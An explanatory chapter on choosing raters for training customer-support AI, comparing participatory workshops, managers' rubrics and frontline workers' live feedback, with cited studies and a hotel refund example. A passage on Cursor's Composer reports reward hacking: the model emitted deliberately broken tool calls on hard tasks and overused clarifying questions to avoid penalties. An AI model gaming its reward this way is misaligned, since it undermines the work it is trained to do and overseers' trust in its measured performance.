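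Comparing options may help people to think, which partly answers the point about fixed preferences. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) includes an interview with someone who had worked on a system for allocating resources, where many participants' priorities changed considerably during the process. A person might start by wanting resources nearby and then, after a series of comparisons, wonder whether poverty should count too. If the same thing happens at the hotel centre, a worker's first fifty ratings may not match the views they hold after two hundred, so the centre should let them revise their earlier ratings.

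Other researchers have tried not to rely on a fixed list. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) describes a study with 388 participants in which some methods had a language model ask people open-ended questions. Procaccia's lecture presents "generative social choice", in which a language model drafts a new statement intended to satisfy a given group of participants and predicts how satisfied each person would be with any statement. To show why a list can fail, Procaccia asks which policy would best have addressed Britain's deepest problems in 2016 and offers leaving the European Union, staying in it, exiling the royal family to California or replacing British cuisine with French.

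These methods can add options that nobody had listed. They help less when the deployer has ruled out the option people want, or when the groups really want opposite things. According to *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), few papers on participatory machine learning deal with such conflicts between groups. The objection therefore still holds against a deployer that lets workers and customers take part only through comparisons.

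### Editors write the rules

An online encyclopedia in a Nordic country tried a more open method when it built a chatbot to answer questions using its articles. Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial Alignment*, held two workshops there, each with four senior editors. In the first, the editors discussed what they wanted and what worried them. They had clear feelings about tone but couldn't turn them into instructions for a model.

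Before the second workshop, the researchers sent the editors 20 real questions with the prototype's answers, and each editor chose three to correct as they would in their normal work. When the group met, the editors explained their corrections, turned them into a list of values and rules, and worked through the contradictions. The researchers then showed them four answers written in deliberately unsuitable styles, including one like a social-media post with emojis. From then on, every correction had to be based on a value or rule in the list. If the editors thought a correction was necessary but nothing in the list supported it, they changed the list.

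Seeing the unsuitable answers helped the editors put into words rules they hadn't managed to state before. They didn't want the system to address readers directly, guess at their background or use figurative language. Raters comparing two chatty answers would have had no way to tell the developers that they didn't want the system to chat. The finished standard had five values and twelve rules, and the developers replaced the conversational format with an impersonal one that opens with a summary. They did this mainly through the model's instructions, the information it was given and constraints on its output, without fine-tuning it.

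Enni and colleagues report this change of format, but they didn't measure how often the answers followed the twelve rules before and after it. Nor did they test whether readers understood the new answers better, which matters because managers cared more than the editors did about reaching young and less educated readers. *RescueLens* (2025) describes a language-model tool, designed with 412 Food Rescue, that found 96% of the problems in volunteers' feedback; 71% of what it flagged was a real problem. These figures measure how well the tool sorts feedback, not whether a model obeys rules written by staff. T-Tech measured its assistant before and after adding new checks, but developers wrote those checks.

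The editors' standard also had no formal protection, since management owned the project and could override the rules without asking the editors. Enni and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest making editors co-owners and allowing only a formal editorial process to change the standard. They also note that the early Scandinavian projects focused on workers and mostly left out readers and the wider public, but leave open how to include these groups.

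### What a vendor leaves open

The encyclopedia's editors could shape the chatbot but not the commercial model underneath it. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) calls this limit the "participatory ceiling" and gives two reasons for it. The companies that build general models have little incentive to share control, and a model meant for every possible use gives participants nothing definite to discuss. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of a tutoring tool in their own classroom, but much less about whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions".

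Suresh and colleagues divide AI systems into layers. The general model is the foundation, and a particular application, such as the hotel centre's assistant, is the surface. They propose a "subfloor" between the two for a whole field such as healthcare, with shared data, fine-tuned models, audits and rules that unions or non-profits might own. One clinic may have too few recordings of a dialect to test a transcription tool, but patients' organisations could pool theirs. Their examples are hypothetical. For hotels, several booking companies, a union and a consumer organisation might together maintain a collection of refund cases.

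The centre's workers and guests can help decide whether to use a model for refunds, what examples to train it on and when it should hand over to a person, but they can't choose what the vendor trained it on. Downloading an open-weight model lets the centre control later training and when to change versions, but it doesn't undo the original training.

A deployer that trains its own model can shut its staff out of decisions just as a vendor can. Suresh and colleagues class ordinary RLHF as consultation, the weakest of their four levels of participation, because raters can only rank outputs against goals that developers have set. *FAccT-Checked* (2026) quotes a review in which only 8 of 80 participatory projects let people influence the type of model, the factors it used, its objective or its decision thresholds. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, mapped 131 projects, mostly civic and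 humanitarian, and found participation most often in defining the problem, evaluation and governance, and less often in developing or training the model. The hotel centre could do better by involving workers in setting the reward weights, since they can discuss whether a false deadline is worse than a cold tone without knowing how training works.

### When journalists wanted to take part

Staff may not want to be involved. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *Gradual Voluntary Participation*, interviewed ten people at a local newsroom in continental Europe, including its director and its social media manager, about generative AI in their work. Eight would take part in decisions about it only on certain conditions.

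Participation seemed real to the journalists when it concerned the rules: which uses the newsroom allowed, who decided, when to tell readers about AI and what would happen after a mistake. They were less interested in configuring the software. Field reporters, though, cared more about having clear guidelines than about writing them. All ten journalists brought up training, and several asked for practical sessions during working hours. One had taken a general AI course that gave no guidelines for the job.

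Giving feedback to technology companies felt like extra work to some journalists when it came on top of their deadlines. One would do it only if it counted as paid working time. Another called everything outside journalism "an appendage to my job" and didn't want to become a coordinator. Others were keen to tell the companies where their tools failed.

This evidence comes from one small newsroom, where staff were mostly describing how they would want to participate, not drawing on experience. Their conditions are plausible, though, and they create a problem for recruitment. If the hotel centre asks for unpaid volunteers, it will mostly hear from people with spare time or a strong interest in AI, and the worker who takes angry handovers all evening may have neither.

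### A procedure for the hotel centre

The centre could start with six to eight workers, chosen to cover every shift and any outside contractor, including at least two who dislike the assistant. The group also needs a quality reviewer and the manager responsible for refunds. Workers should probably meet once without the manager, since some won't criticise a policy in front of the person who wrote it.

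Guests are harder to recruit. Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed 18 people who run participatory projects and found that they relied heavily on existing relationships and struggled to involve people who were affected by a system but didn't use it. The centre can write to guests whose refunds it refused, pay them for their time and ask a consumer organisation to find others who gave up without complaining. Groups of this size can uncover problems and missing options, but the centre would need a larger sample of guests to learn how common a view is.

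The participants would then work through these steps before anyone rates a reply for training:

1. Decide which chats the assistant may answer, which it may only draft and which it should leave alone. This comes before the demonstration, while "leave it alone" is still a realistic answer.
2. Have each person correct three real chats in advance and explain the corrections to the group.
3. Turn the corrections into draft rules. Where people disagree, record who wanted what and why, including any complaint about the refund policy itself.
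4. Test the rules on deliberately bad replies, such as a gushing apology or a refusal in legal language, and add whatever is missing.
5. Agree how to measure success, and run the current model on a fixed set of test chats so that there is something to compare with later.
6. Write the rating questions. Include "neither reply is acceptable", with room to write a better one, and try the questions on a few people who missed the workshop.

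Before the first meeting, the centre has to promise to pay participants for their time, reduce their other work to make room for it, and keep what they say out of their performance reviews. It should also state which questions they will decide and which they will only advise on, and commit to giving written reasons whenever a manager overrides a rule. Where the law requires the employer to consult workers, a workshop may not meet that requirement.

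The centre should also set a date for the same people to see the test results and revise the rules, and reserve engineering time for the changes. Someone has to rerun the test chats whenever the vendor replaces the underlying model, because a rule that worked in the old version may fail in the new one. The centre should agree in advance which results would make it take the assistant off refund chats.

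## Managers and quality reviewers as raters

A manager can shape an assistant without comparing two replies. At the hotel centre, the training data can include the refund policy one manager writes, the scores quality reviewers give a sample of finished chats, and a senior person's decisions about which workers are good at the job.

### From a refund policy to a reward

Engineers can put a written policy in the prompt. They can also have a language model check thousands of draft replies against the policy and use the verdicts as ratings. The checking model also applies the policy to cases that the policy's author never thought about.

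A reference answer is a reply that a manager or reviewer has approved as correct. In supervised fine-tuning, the assistant learns to reproduce it. In reinforcement learning, a checking model can reward replies that match it, but this penalises good replies that the manager or reviewer didn't think of. If the reference answer tells guests to contact the hotel themselves, an assistant that offers to do it for them may score lower.

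Many support centres already have quality scores. The hotel centre could train only on chats above a certain score, or train a reward model to predict the score. But managers probably wrote the score sheet to coach staff, and it may include points for things that matter little in an assistant, such as remembering the greeting.

When replies are scored with a rubric, much depends on how the points are assigned. Suppose the centre gives a reply four points for stating the cancellation deadline correctly, three for staying within the refund policy, two for closing the chat without a handover and one for using the guest's name. The refusal (B) could earn all ten points, while the handover (C) gets eight and the goodwill credit (A) seven. If each point adds one unit of reward and β, the weight of the drift penalty, is 1, the ideal result of RLHF multiplies the odds of B against C by exp(2), or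 about 7.4, even though nobody has compared the two. Without the points for avoiding a handover, B and C would score the same. T-Tech's developers used a similar method when they turned reviewers' findings into checks.

A manager's own messages can also serve as training data. For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 23 managers and workers about "manager clones", systems trained on a manager's communications and past decisions. Both groups worried about who would be accountable for what a clone did.

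### Choosing whom to imitate

Managers can also influence an assistant by deciding whose work it should copy. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support workers at a large company that sells business software to small American firms. In 2020 and 2021 the company gave some of the workers a tool built on GPT-3, an early large language model. The tool suggested replies during chats, which workers could use, edit or ignore.

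The tool's vendor fine-tuned the model on past chats labelled with outcomes, such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took. It gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Further training, similar to InstructGPT's, favoured empathy, relevant technical documents and professional language.

The company measured its workers by average chat length, the share of problems they solved and a customer survey score. Managers estimated that bonuses for meeting targets made up 20% to 40% of a typical worker's pay. The company's standards had therefore probably influenced the chats before the vendor chose which ones to emphasise.

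Giving top performers' chats extra weight can give a small group a lot of influence. If they write a fifth of the chats and each counts three times, their chats make up about 43% of the training weight. Whoever defines "top performer" then has a large say in how the assistant behaves. At the hotel centre, a ranking based only on speed might favour workers who refuse refunds quickly over those who ring the hotel.

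Workers with the tool solved 15% more problems per hour on average, but the effect varied widely. The least skilled fifth, as ranked by speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction, improved by 36%. With the tool, workers with two months' experience did as well as workers with more than six months' experience did without it. The most skilled fifth had no significant gain in productivity, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Workers with more than a year's experience got a little faster, but the quality of their work also fell slightly.

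Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool passed on the best workers' methods to novices. The best workers had little to learn from their own methods, and a ready-made suggestion may have distracted them or led them to accept it instead of writing something better. During software outages, workers who had followed the suggestions closely still finished chats faster than before they had the tool, so they seem to have learned from it.

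A good argument for using managers' measures to choose examples is that a model trained on good workers' chats can pick up habits no manager has described. For example, top support workers often ask more questions before they offer a solution, which takes time at first but avoids solving the wrong problem. Managers at the company had little time for coaching and often just told workers to improve a weak number, such as handling time.

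However, the study compared workers with and without the tool. It didn't compare a tool trained mostly on top performers with one trained equally on everybody, so it can't show how much of the gain came from giving top performers extra weight. The gain was mainly in speed and the number of chats a worker could handle at once, while average customer satisfaction hardly changed.

Choosing whom to imitate may also get harder over time. The best workers followed more of the suggestions as the months passed, and their chats were still a source of training data, so later versions could learn partly from the tool's own earlier suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no decline during their study, since workers who received later versions gained about as much in their first month as those who received earlier ones. The hotel centre could guard against this problem by recording which replies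 began as suggestions and having some experienced workers write without them.

### How much of a rating comes from the manager

Organisational psychologists have long compared the ratings that managers, colleagues and workers give to the same person's work. In these studies the raters judged people, usually on their overall job performance, so the findings are only a rough guide to how managers would rate a model's replies.

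Workers and their managers agree only weakly about how well the workers do their jobs. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (Heidemeier and Moser, 2009) combined 115 samples covering 37,752 people and found a correlation of .22 between people's ratings of themselves and their supervisors' ratings, or .34 after correction for measurement error. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) In Western samples, people also tended to rate themselves higher than their supervisors did. If a hotel worker and a manager each chose the worker's best chats for training, they could easily choose different ones.

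*Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010) cites two older meta-analyses, by Harris and Schaubroeck and by Conway and Huffcutt, for the conventional view that people at the same level of an organisation share a perspective. Conway and Huffcutt found an average correlation of .40 between raters at the same level and .22 between raters at different levels.

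*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) puts the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same worker's job performance at .65 overall and .68 for nonmanagerial jobs. For years researchers relied on a lower estimate of .52 from Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt's *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996).

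Much of the variation in performance ratings comes from the individual rater. In *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000) analysed ratings of about 4,500 managers in two data sets. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager, and the managers also rated themselves. The raters' personal tendencies accounted for 62% of the variation in one data set and 53% in the other, while the performance of the manager being rated accounted for only 21% and 25%.

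Scullen and colleagues found that a rater's position mattered little, but Hoffman and colleagues argued that the study's method hid an outlook shared by people at the same level. In Hoffman and colleagues' analysis, position explained 22% of the variation, though individual raters' tendencies still explained 58%. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues criticised both methods in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*. In one of their samples, differences in how each level saw a particular person accounted for 19% of the variation, almost as much as the person's general performance (20%).

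The dispute affects which raters a deployer should choose. If managers mostly differ as individuals, a reward model trained on two of them will learn those two people's habits, and adding more managers will help. If managers share an outlook, adding more will give a clearer picture of that outlook but won't show what workers or customers see. Both effects are probably present, so the hotel centre needs several managers for questions about policy and other groups for other questions.

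If the correlation of .65 also held for ratings of replies, about 65% of the variation in one manager's scores would be common to managers generally, and 35% would come from that manager's tastes and errors. If those tastes and errors were independent between managers, averaging the scores of three managers who had rated the same replies would cut the individual part to a third of its size. The common share would then rise to .65/(.65 + .35/3), or about 85%.

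Collecting three times as many ratings from one manager would be much less useful than collecting ratings from three managers. The extra ratings would average out slips and bad moods, but a manager who dislikes apologies would keep marking them down. Training would then make apologies rarer, whether or not they made replies worse.

A manager's general strictness distorts scores but not preference pairs, because a manager comparing two replies is equally strict with both. If a strict reviewer scores all the night shift's chats, a reward model may learn that replies common at night, such as handovers, are bad. The centre can avoid this by giving each reviewer a random mix of chats.

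Scores from a detailed rubric may also contain less information than they appear to. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues studied supervisors who rated people on several qualities (*Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*). Differences between those qualities explained only 1% to 11% of the variation in ratings, while effects related to the rater explained more than 49%. A manager who scores a refund reply for accuracy, clarity and tone may similarly be recording one overall impression three times. This is another reason for the centre to divide the questions among different groups.

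There is reason to expect raters to agree more about a model's replies than about a worker's performance, because two reviewers of a chat read the same words. Two supervisors may have seen a worker in different situations, so some of their disagreement could reflect real differences in how the worker performed. Jackson and colleagues also cite a provisional estimate of around .8 for studies in which two raters watched the same person at the same time. The hotel centre's reviews would be closer to this, though the raters in those studies worked in specific occupations such as healthcare and occupational safety.

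### When the official standard misses part of the work

Even if managers agree on a standard, it can leave out parts of what experts do. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) draws on 11 months spent in the radiology department of a large American hospital while it evaluated five AI tools. Developers had reported high accuracy for all five, measured against "ground truth", labels from qualified experts that the developers treated as correct answers. In the hospital's own trials, none of the tools met expectations.

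One tool estimated a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. Doctors do this by comparing the image with an atlas of examples. They use different atlases and methods, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day, so a single "correct" age hides the uncertainty. Another tool examined one mammogram at a time, while radiologists combine many sources of information and may order further tests.

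The 23 managers in the study were doctors, and most still did diagnostic work. The conflict was therefore between a recorded standard and the way experts work, not between managers and staff. The managers' own expertise probably helped them work out why the tools had disappointed. A quality reviewer at the hotel centre who has never handled a refund might not notice what was missing.

Similarly, reviewers who see only a transcript can check whether the assistant quoted the booking terms correctly, but not whether an experienced worker would have rung the hotel first and found it willing to make an exception. An assistant could match their scores almost perfectly and still do the job badly. The centre should therefore try it on live refund chats, with workers checking its drafts.

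Hiring raises the same difficulty, because someone has to decide what a correct answer is. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* gives the example of training data that labels each past applicant "good candidate" or "not a good candidate". Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2021), in *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, followed developers for two years as they built a hiring system for a large international organisation. The developers first wanted to keep the hiring experts "out the loop", but ended up alternating between excluding and including their expertise. A deployer that plans to train only on management's records may likewise need workers' help to interpret them.

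### What managers can judge well

The company has to answer for what the assistant promises, which is a reason to rely on managers and to have other raters extend their judgment, in Coyne's sense. Managers are also more likely to know the law and the total cost. A worker sees one stranded guest and a £20 credit, while a manager can see that giving the credit in 5% of 10,000 monthly chats would cost £10,000 a month. The manager may also have legal advice on when the company must refund a booking regardless of its terms. There is some evidence that managers are more consistent as well. Viswesvaran and colleagues found that supervisors agreed with one another more than peers did, although agreement doesn't make them right.

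Managers' accountability is a weaker argument for letting them decide when someone else has to face the customer. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people who used AI systems at work. The five in finance had to explain an automated system's loan decisions to customers. Similarly, a hotel worker who takes over a chat with an angry guest will have to defend a refusal that managers' ratings encouraged. Managers would have a better claim to decide if they also handled complaints about the rules they set.

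Managers' distance from the work is harder to fix. Those at the software company could review only a small fraction of each worker's chats, and the company paid bonuses for results it could count, such as chats per hour. A manager used to judging people by such numbers could easily reward an assistant for short chats and few handovers too. Even an honest manager may do this without noticing, because a closed chat looks like a solved problem on the weekly report.

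The hotel centre should therefore rely on managers for policy, law and cost, and have at least three of them rate some of the same replies. Before they start, each could spend a shift answering refund chats. Any rubric item that rewards speed or avoiding a handover needs a separate justification, since it may save the centre money by leaving the guest's problem unsolved.

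## Frontline workers as raters

Frontline workers can judge a draft while the customer is still waiting and the booking record is open, whereas a quality reviewer usually judges a chat after it has ended. Workers also produce feedback by doing their jobs, because each time they accept, correct or delete a draft, they leave a record that a deployer can train on, although it is hard to work out what those actions mean.

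### Four judgments on each case at Airbnb

Zhao and colleagues had 40 of Airbnb's support workers rate suggestions while answering customers in the United States by message, where they had hours to reply. Each worker annotated about 11 cases a day, for a total of more than 5,000. For each case, the system searched a library of policies, guides and past cases and drafted two replies from what it found, and the worker then made four judgments.

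| Judgment | What the worker recorded | What it trained | Agreement, old method | Agreement, live work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which reply was better, and by how much | The model that writes replies | 0.635 | 0.832 |
| Adoption | Whether they would use a suggestion, and why | The same model, partly as a filter on preferences | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| Relevance | Whether each source suited the case | The models that find and rank sources | 0.436 | 0.923 |
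| Missing knowledge | Any source or fact the system should have had | The models that find and rank sources | Not measured | About 0.76 in a later test |

Airbnb turned the preferences into pairs and trained on them with ORPO, a method related to DPO that doesn't need the starting model as a reference. Sources that workers marked as relevant or added themselves became positive examples for the search and ranking models, and those they marked as irrelevant became negative ones. Previously, people had labelled past and simulated chats in spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool. An update took three months that way and weeks with live ratings.

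"Agreement" in the table means that reviewers, both human and automated, found a rating consistent with the reply the worker actually sent, not that workers agreed with one another. Live ratings may have had a built-in advantage, since the person who rated the drafts also wrote the reply. The high figure for preferences may not be stable, because it was only about 67% in a later test on about 2,000 cases.

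That later test compared ratings made during a case with ratings made after it. The delay made almost no difference to the first three judgments, but agreement on missing knowledge fell from 76.5% to 63.9%, perhaps because workers forgot what they had looked up. Each judgment took a median of one to two minutes, so rating 11 cases a day would take roughly an hour. Airbnb found that the workers who annotated stayed about as productive as their colleagues, but warned that they might tire of the task over a longer period.

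Training on the live ratings improved every part of the system. The search found 70.8% of relevant sources, up from 63.4% before training and compared with 67.0% after training on the old kind of labels. Helpfulness rose from 0.658 to 0.713, compared with 0.691 with the old labels. In direct comparisons, people preferred the new model's reply 60% of the time and the old model's 33%, and workers adopted 4.5% more suggestions. The test cases came from the same live process as the new training data, which probably favoured the model trained on that data.

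The pilot didn't measure customer outcomes. Zhao and colleagues list customer satisfaction and time to resolution among the things to evaluate in future. Their results show that workers liked and used more of the suggestions, but not whether guests were better off.

### Liking a reply and sending it

Airbnb's most useful result for other deployers is that training only on replies workers had both clearly preferred and adopted made the model more helpful and raised its citation accuracy by about 11%. Training on clear preferences alone raised helpfulness three times as much but made citations less accurate.

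The helpfulness score combines GPT-4's verdicts with those of a model trained on earlier preferences. It is therefore partly a prediction of which reply a support expert would like, so training on preferences was likely to raise it. Citation accuracy compares the sources a reply cites with those a person cited for the same case. It is the number of sources on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Even with the filter, citation accuracy was only 0.137, so the lists had little in common.

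A worker may prefer a reply that is still unfit to send, because the other reply may be worse. Preferring a reply also has no consequences for the worker, while sending it can bring back an angry customer. Suppose one draft at the hotel centre warmly promises a stranded guest a refund within three days, and another gives the correct figure of ten days in a flat tone. A worker might prefer the first as a piece of writing, then check the record and send the second. If the centre trains the model only on the preference, the model will make more warm but false promises.

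Airbnb's reviewers found several contradictions between what workers marked and what they did. Some workers preferred one reply but used the other. Others rejected a suggestion because of its formatting and then used the same formatting themselves. The deployer should check such cases before training on them, because the contradiction alone doesn't show which judgment was wrong.

The comparison includes no margin of error, and the filter reduced the number of training examples, which may explain part of the lost helpfulness. Even so, recording whether workers adopt a draft takes little effort for any deployer whose workers already see drafts, and it adds a check that preference ratings alone don't provide.

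### What an edit can teach

Edits seem to be even better feedback, because they show what the worker wanted instead. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to use them. A deployer can train the model to copy the corrected text, train it to prefer that text to its own draft, or penalize it for the changes so that its later drafts need fewer.

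Each method can mislead. If a hurried worker corrects only the date in a clumsy reply, a model trained to copy the edited reply also learns the clumsy wording. Treating the edit as a preference avoids this because it assumes only that the edited reply is better than the original. Counting changes gives a rewritten greeting more weight than a corrected digit in a refund, even though the wrong digit is the more serious error. In tests with simulated users, Misra and colleagues got better results by training several versions of a model and choosing among them based on how much the users edited.

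T-Tech had evidence from live use that the choice of method matters. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the company that proposes each next step in the support software, such as opening a form, sending a message or closing a chat. When a step affects the customer, a worker either approves it or rejects it and does something else.

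The team studied 9,370 rejected suggestions from four days of work and estimated from samples that 43.2% were wrong and 37.2% were acceptable. When a suggestion was acceptable, the worker might have rejected it to soften the wording, add an emoji or make an optional check first. Workers accepted between 85% and 92% of proposals to click a control, close a chat or transfer it, but only 51% of proposed messages, partly because there are many acceptable ways to write a message.

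Training the model to copy the workers' corrections, alongside ordinary records of their work, raised its accuracy on previously rejected cases from 14.9% to 25.7% and hardly changed its accuracy on ordinary cases. But when the team used DPO on preference pairs made from the corrections, overall accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.0%. DPO makes the rejected step less likely, so it penalised many steps that had been fine. The pairs also came from unusually difficult cases, and many repeated the same pattern, such as a worker clicking a button where the model had proposed a message, so the model could score well by favouring buttons in general.

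T-Tech also used the same feedback to train a second model to predict whether a worker would accept a proposed step. The system acted alone only when that model's confidence was high enough, and it completed 45% of sessions without a worker. Workers' average time per customer fell from 227 seconds to 139, and quality reviewers' scores did not change significantly. A deployer could therefore use ratings to decide when a person should look at a draft, even if the ratings are too noisy to teach the model what to write.

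Clinicians' edits to notes drafted by a model can contain facts that the model had no way of knowing, a problem T-Tech also met in its workers' old replies. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 patient visits in which a clinician had edited a note drafted by software from the company Abridge. They estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that nothing in the model's input supported. The clinician may have seen a test result or spoken to a colleague.

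Jeong and colleagues couldn't publish the real edits, so they used partly artificial ones to test what such additions do in training. They took drafts for 5,821 hospital admissions and had GPT-5.5 revise them to match summaries that clinicians had written. Training three small models on all the revisions made them cover more of what clinicians considered important, but also invent more. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale from 1 to 5.

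The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to find the unsupported additions and undo them before training. This kept much of the improvement and largely stopped the model from inventing details. For ten admissions, nurse practitioners compared the original model's summaries with the new model's. They judged the original's summary better supported by the patient's records in eight cases when the new model was trained on all the edits, but in only one when it was trained on the filtered edits.

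At the hotel centre, a worker might ring a hotel and then add "the hotel has agreed to waive the fee" to a draft. The sentence is true in that chat, but an assistant trained on it may tell other guests the same thing when nobody has called the hotel. The centre could add the record of the call to the assistant's input or leave the sentence out of the training data.

A second Airbnb project shows how such filtering can work in a live support system. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes software that writes case notes during a conversation and lets workers correct them. A language model first rewrote the corrections that failed an initial quality check. Airbnb then trained the note-writing model only on corrections that a language model and human reviewers judged to be clear improvements. Training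 on about 8,000 examples raised the notes' completeness score from 0.824 to 0.842.

This time Airbnb also measured customers' willingness to recommend the company, which didn't change noticeably, while case handling became 3% faster. But that trial compared notes written during a case with a summary at the end, so it can't show what the workers' corrections contributed.

### Programmers who never fill in a rating

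Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI, and it trains its coding model, Composer, on how programmers respond to the model's output. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from use of the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and releases the new version if it passes a set of tests.

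The company updates the model quickly so that the feedback concerns the version it is about to change, which makes training less likely to push a habit past the point where it helps. In a live comparison published in 2026, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but a company that can update a model several times a day can accumulate them quickly.

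Cursor also found two cases of reward hacking. Composer does its work by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer had written a tool call incorrectly, so Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a successful attempt gets a reward of 1 and a failed one gets −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt would get −0.4 on average, while a broken call would get 0 because Cursor discarded those examples. Training therefore favoured the broken call. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

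The other case was subtler because the behaviour is often desirable. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and asking the programmer a clarifying question carried no penalty. With the same simplified numbers, asking has a higher expected reward than editing whenever the edit's chance of success is below 50%. Programmers do want a question when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not discourage further questions. The rate of editing would have collapsed if Cursor had not been monitoring it and changed the reward to keep it stable.

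The hotel centre could easily make the same mistake. If it scores only the chats that the assistant finishes, the assistant can avoid every bad score by handing difficult guests to a worker (reply C). The centre should score handovers separately, based on whether the guest needed a person.

Measuring what programmers accept brings other problems. *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub first designed Copilot to maximise the number of accepted suggestions, then realised that this could favour short, simple ones. It therefore also began counting the accepted characters that stayed in the code. An early version trained with reinforcement learning then wrote completions that were too long and full of comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

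A tool can also raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions. Cursor wanted Tab, its autocomplete model, to do this because unwanted suggestions interrupt programmers, and it is sometimes impossible to predict what a programmer will type next. If Composer, Cursor's coding agent, held back in the same way, it would leave the work unfinished.

For its newer models, Cursor tracks a "Keep Rate", the share of a model's code still in place after fixed periods. This is better evidence than a click, though programmers can keep code that causes trouble later. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor sped up only temporarily, but had lasting increases in code complexity and warnings from automated checks.

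Cursor is exploring how to tailor Composer to individual organisations. An organisation's programmers could then shape the model without choosing to rate anything. The organisation would need to tell them this was happening, and to check that the model was learning their good practices rather than learning from code they had been too busy to remove.

### What workers know

Bell argues that workers know important parts of their jobs that managers see only from a distance, such as how much care a fragile item needs in a warehouse or what leaves a customer satisfied. T-Tech's support workers rejected some of the model's suggestions because they knew about a current service incident or had seen a picture that the model couldn't read. In Airbnb's support system, the category of missing knowledge included working practices that nobody had written down.

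Workers also know when a rule is wrong for a particular case. In the Amazon returns system that Poddar and colleagues describe, workers could report when the software wrongly withheld a refund, and could suggest new replies. As Amazon added these to its collection of ready-made replies, the share of contacts that workers could resolve using the collection rose from 39% to 46.3% for questions about existing returns, and from 52% to 56.6% for new returns. These gains came from the new replies, not from training the model that ranked them.

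Workers also often see what happens after a reply is sent. A hotel worker may know that guests who are told "the hotel will contact you" write again the next morning because the hotel never contacted them. A manager might still approve that sentence, and a guest might be happy with it on the evening they receive it.

A preference pair is a poor way to pass on this kind of knowledge. If the worker picks the handover because one hotel chain makes exceptions on weekdays, the training data contain the choice but not the reason, so the assistant may learn to hand over every similar chat. It would be better to add the fact about the hotel chain to the assistant's sources, where someone can check it and remove it when it stops being true.

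Partnership on AI's *AI-Creating Companies* notes that managers buy workplace AI while some of the least powerful employees use it, so a vendor that listens to its buyers may not learn what these workers know.

### Shortcuts and habits

A worker may accept a draft only because it wasn't worth changing. If a correction takes 40 seconds and the flaw will cause the worker no trouble, accepting the draft makes sense. Training on these acceptances teaches the assistant that the flaw is fine. The flaws most likely to survive are those that only customers would notice, such as a cold tone or a vague explanation.

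*Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people writing with AI often accepted a suggestion as long as it didn't contradict what they wanted to say. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students accepted 65% of flawed writing suggestions when they only had to choose, but 41% when they also had to write a reason. Their acceptance of sound suggestions did not fall significantly. The size of the effect could be quite different for employees with a queue of customers to answer.

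Requiring a written reason for every draft would use up much of the time that the drafts save. The hotel centre could instead require reasons for only a random sample and use it to estimate how many poor drafts its workers usually let through. For the rest, it could use the finer labels that Borovkov and colleagues suggest, such as "acceptable as is", "acceptable with minor edits", "incorrect" and "missing verification". These labels would at least distinguish matters of taste from mistakes.

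Personal style is difficult to filter out automatically. When Jeong and colleagues had a language model sort edits into general improvements and personal preferences, it matched the experts on 13 of 25 edits, though the experts were unanimous on only 16. Two of the three models also improved less when the supposedly personal edits were removed, so some of those edits were probably useful to other clinicians. The centre could keep an edit that several workers make independently and treat one worker's habitual emoji as a personal setting.

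Some of the workers' habits break the rules. The form that T-Tech's quality reviewers use to score staff lists errors such as failing to verify a customer's identity, giving false information and closing a chat at the wrong time. A model trained to imitate workers will learn these errors wherever they are common, and checking whether the workers agree won't reveal them. But workers may have good reasons for a shortcut, especially if the official procedure is slow or doesn't work. Someone at the hotel centre should ask why workers take a shortcut before removing examples of it, because the policy may need correcting more than the assistant does.

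Workers who expect the assistant to replace them have another reason to rate it poorly, and staff who work fast have a reason to approve whatever clears the queue. The centre could reduce the second problem by scheduling time for ratings. It should also keep acceptance rates out of performance targets, because if a manager praises the team that accepts the most drafts, the rate will rise whether or not the drafts improve.

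## Customers as raters

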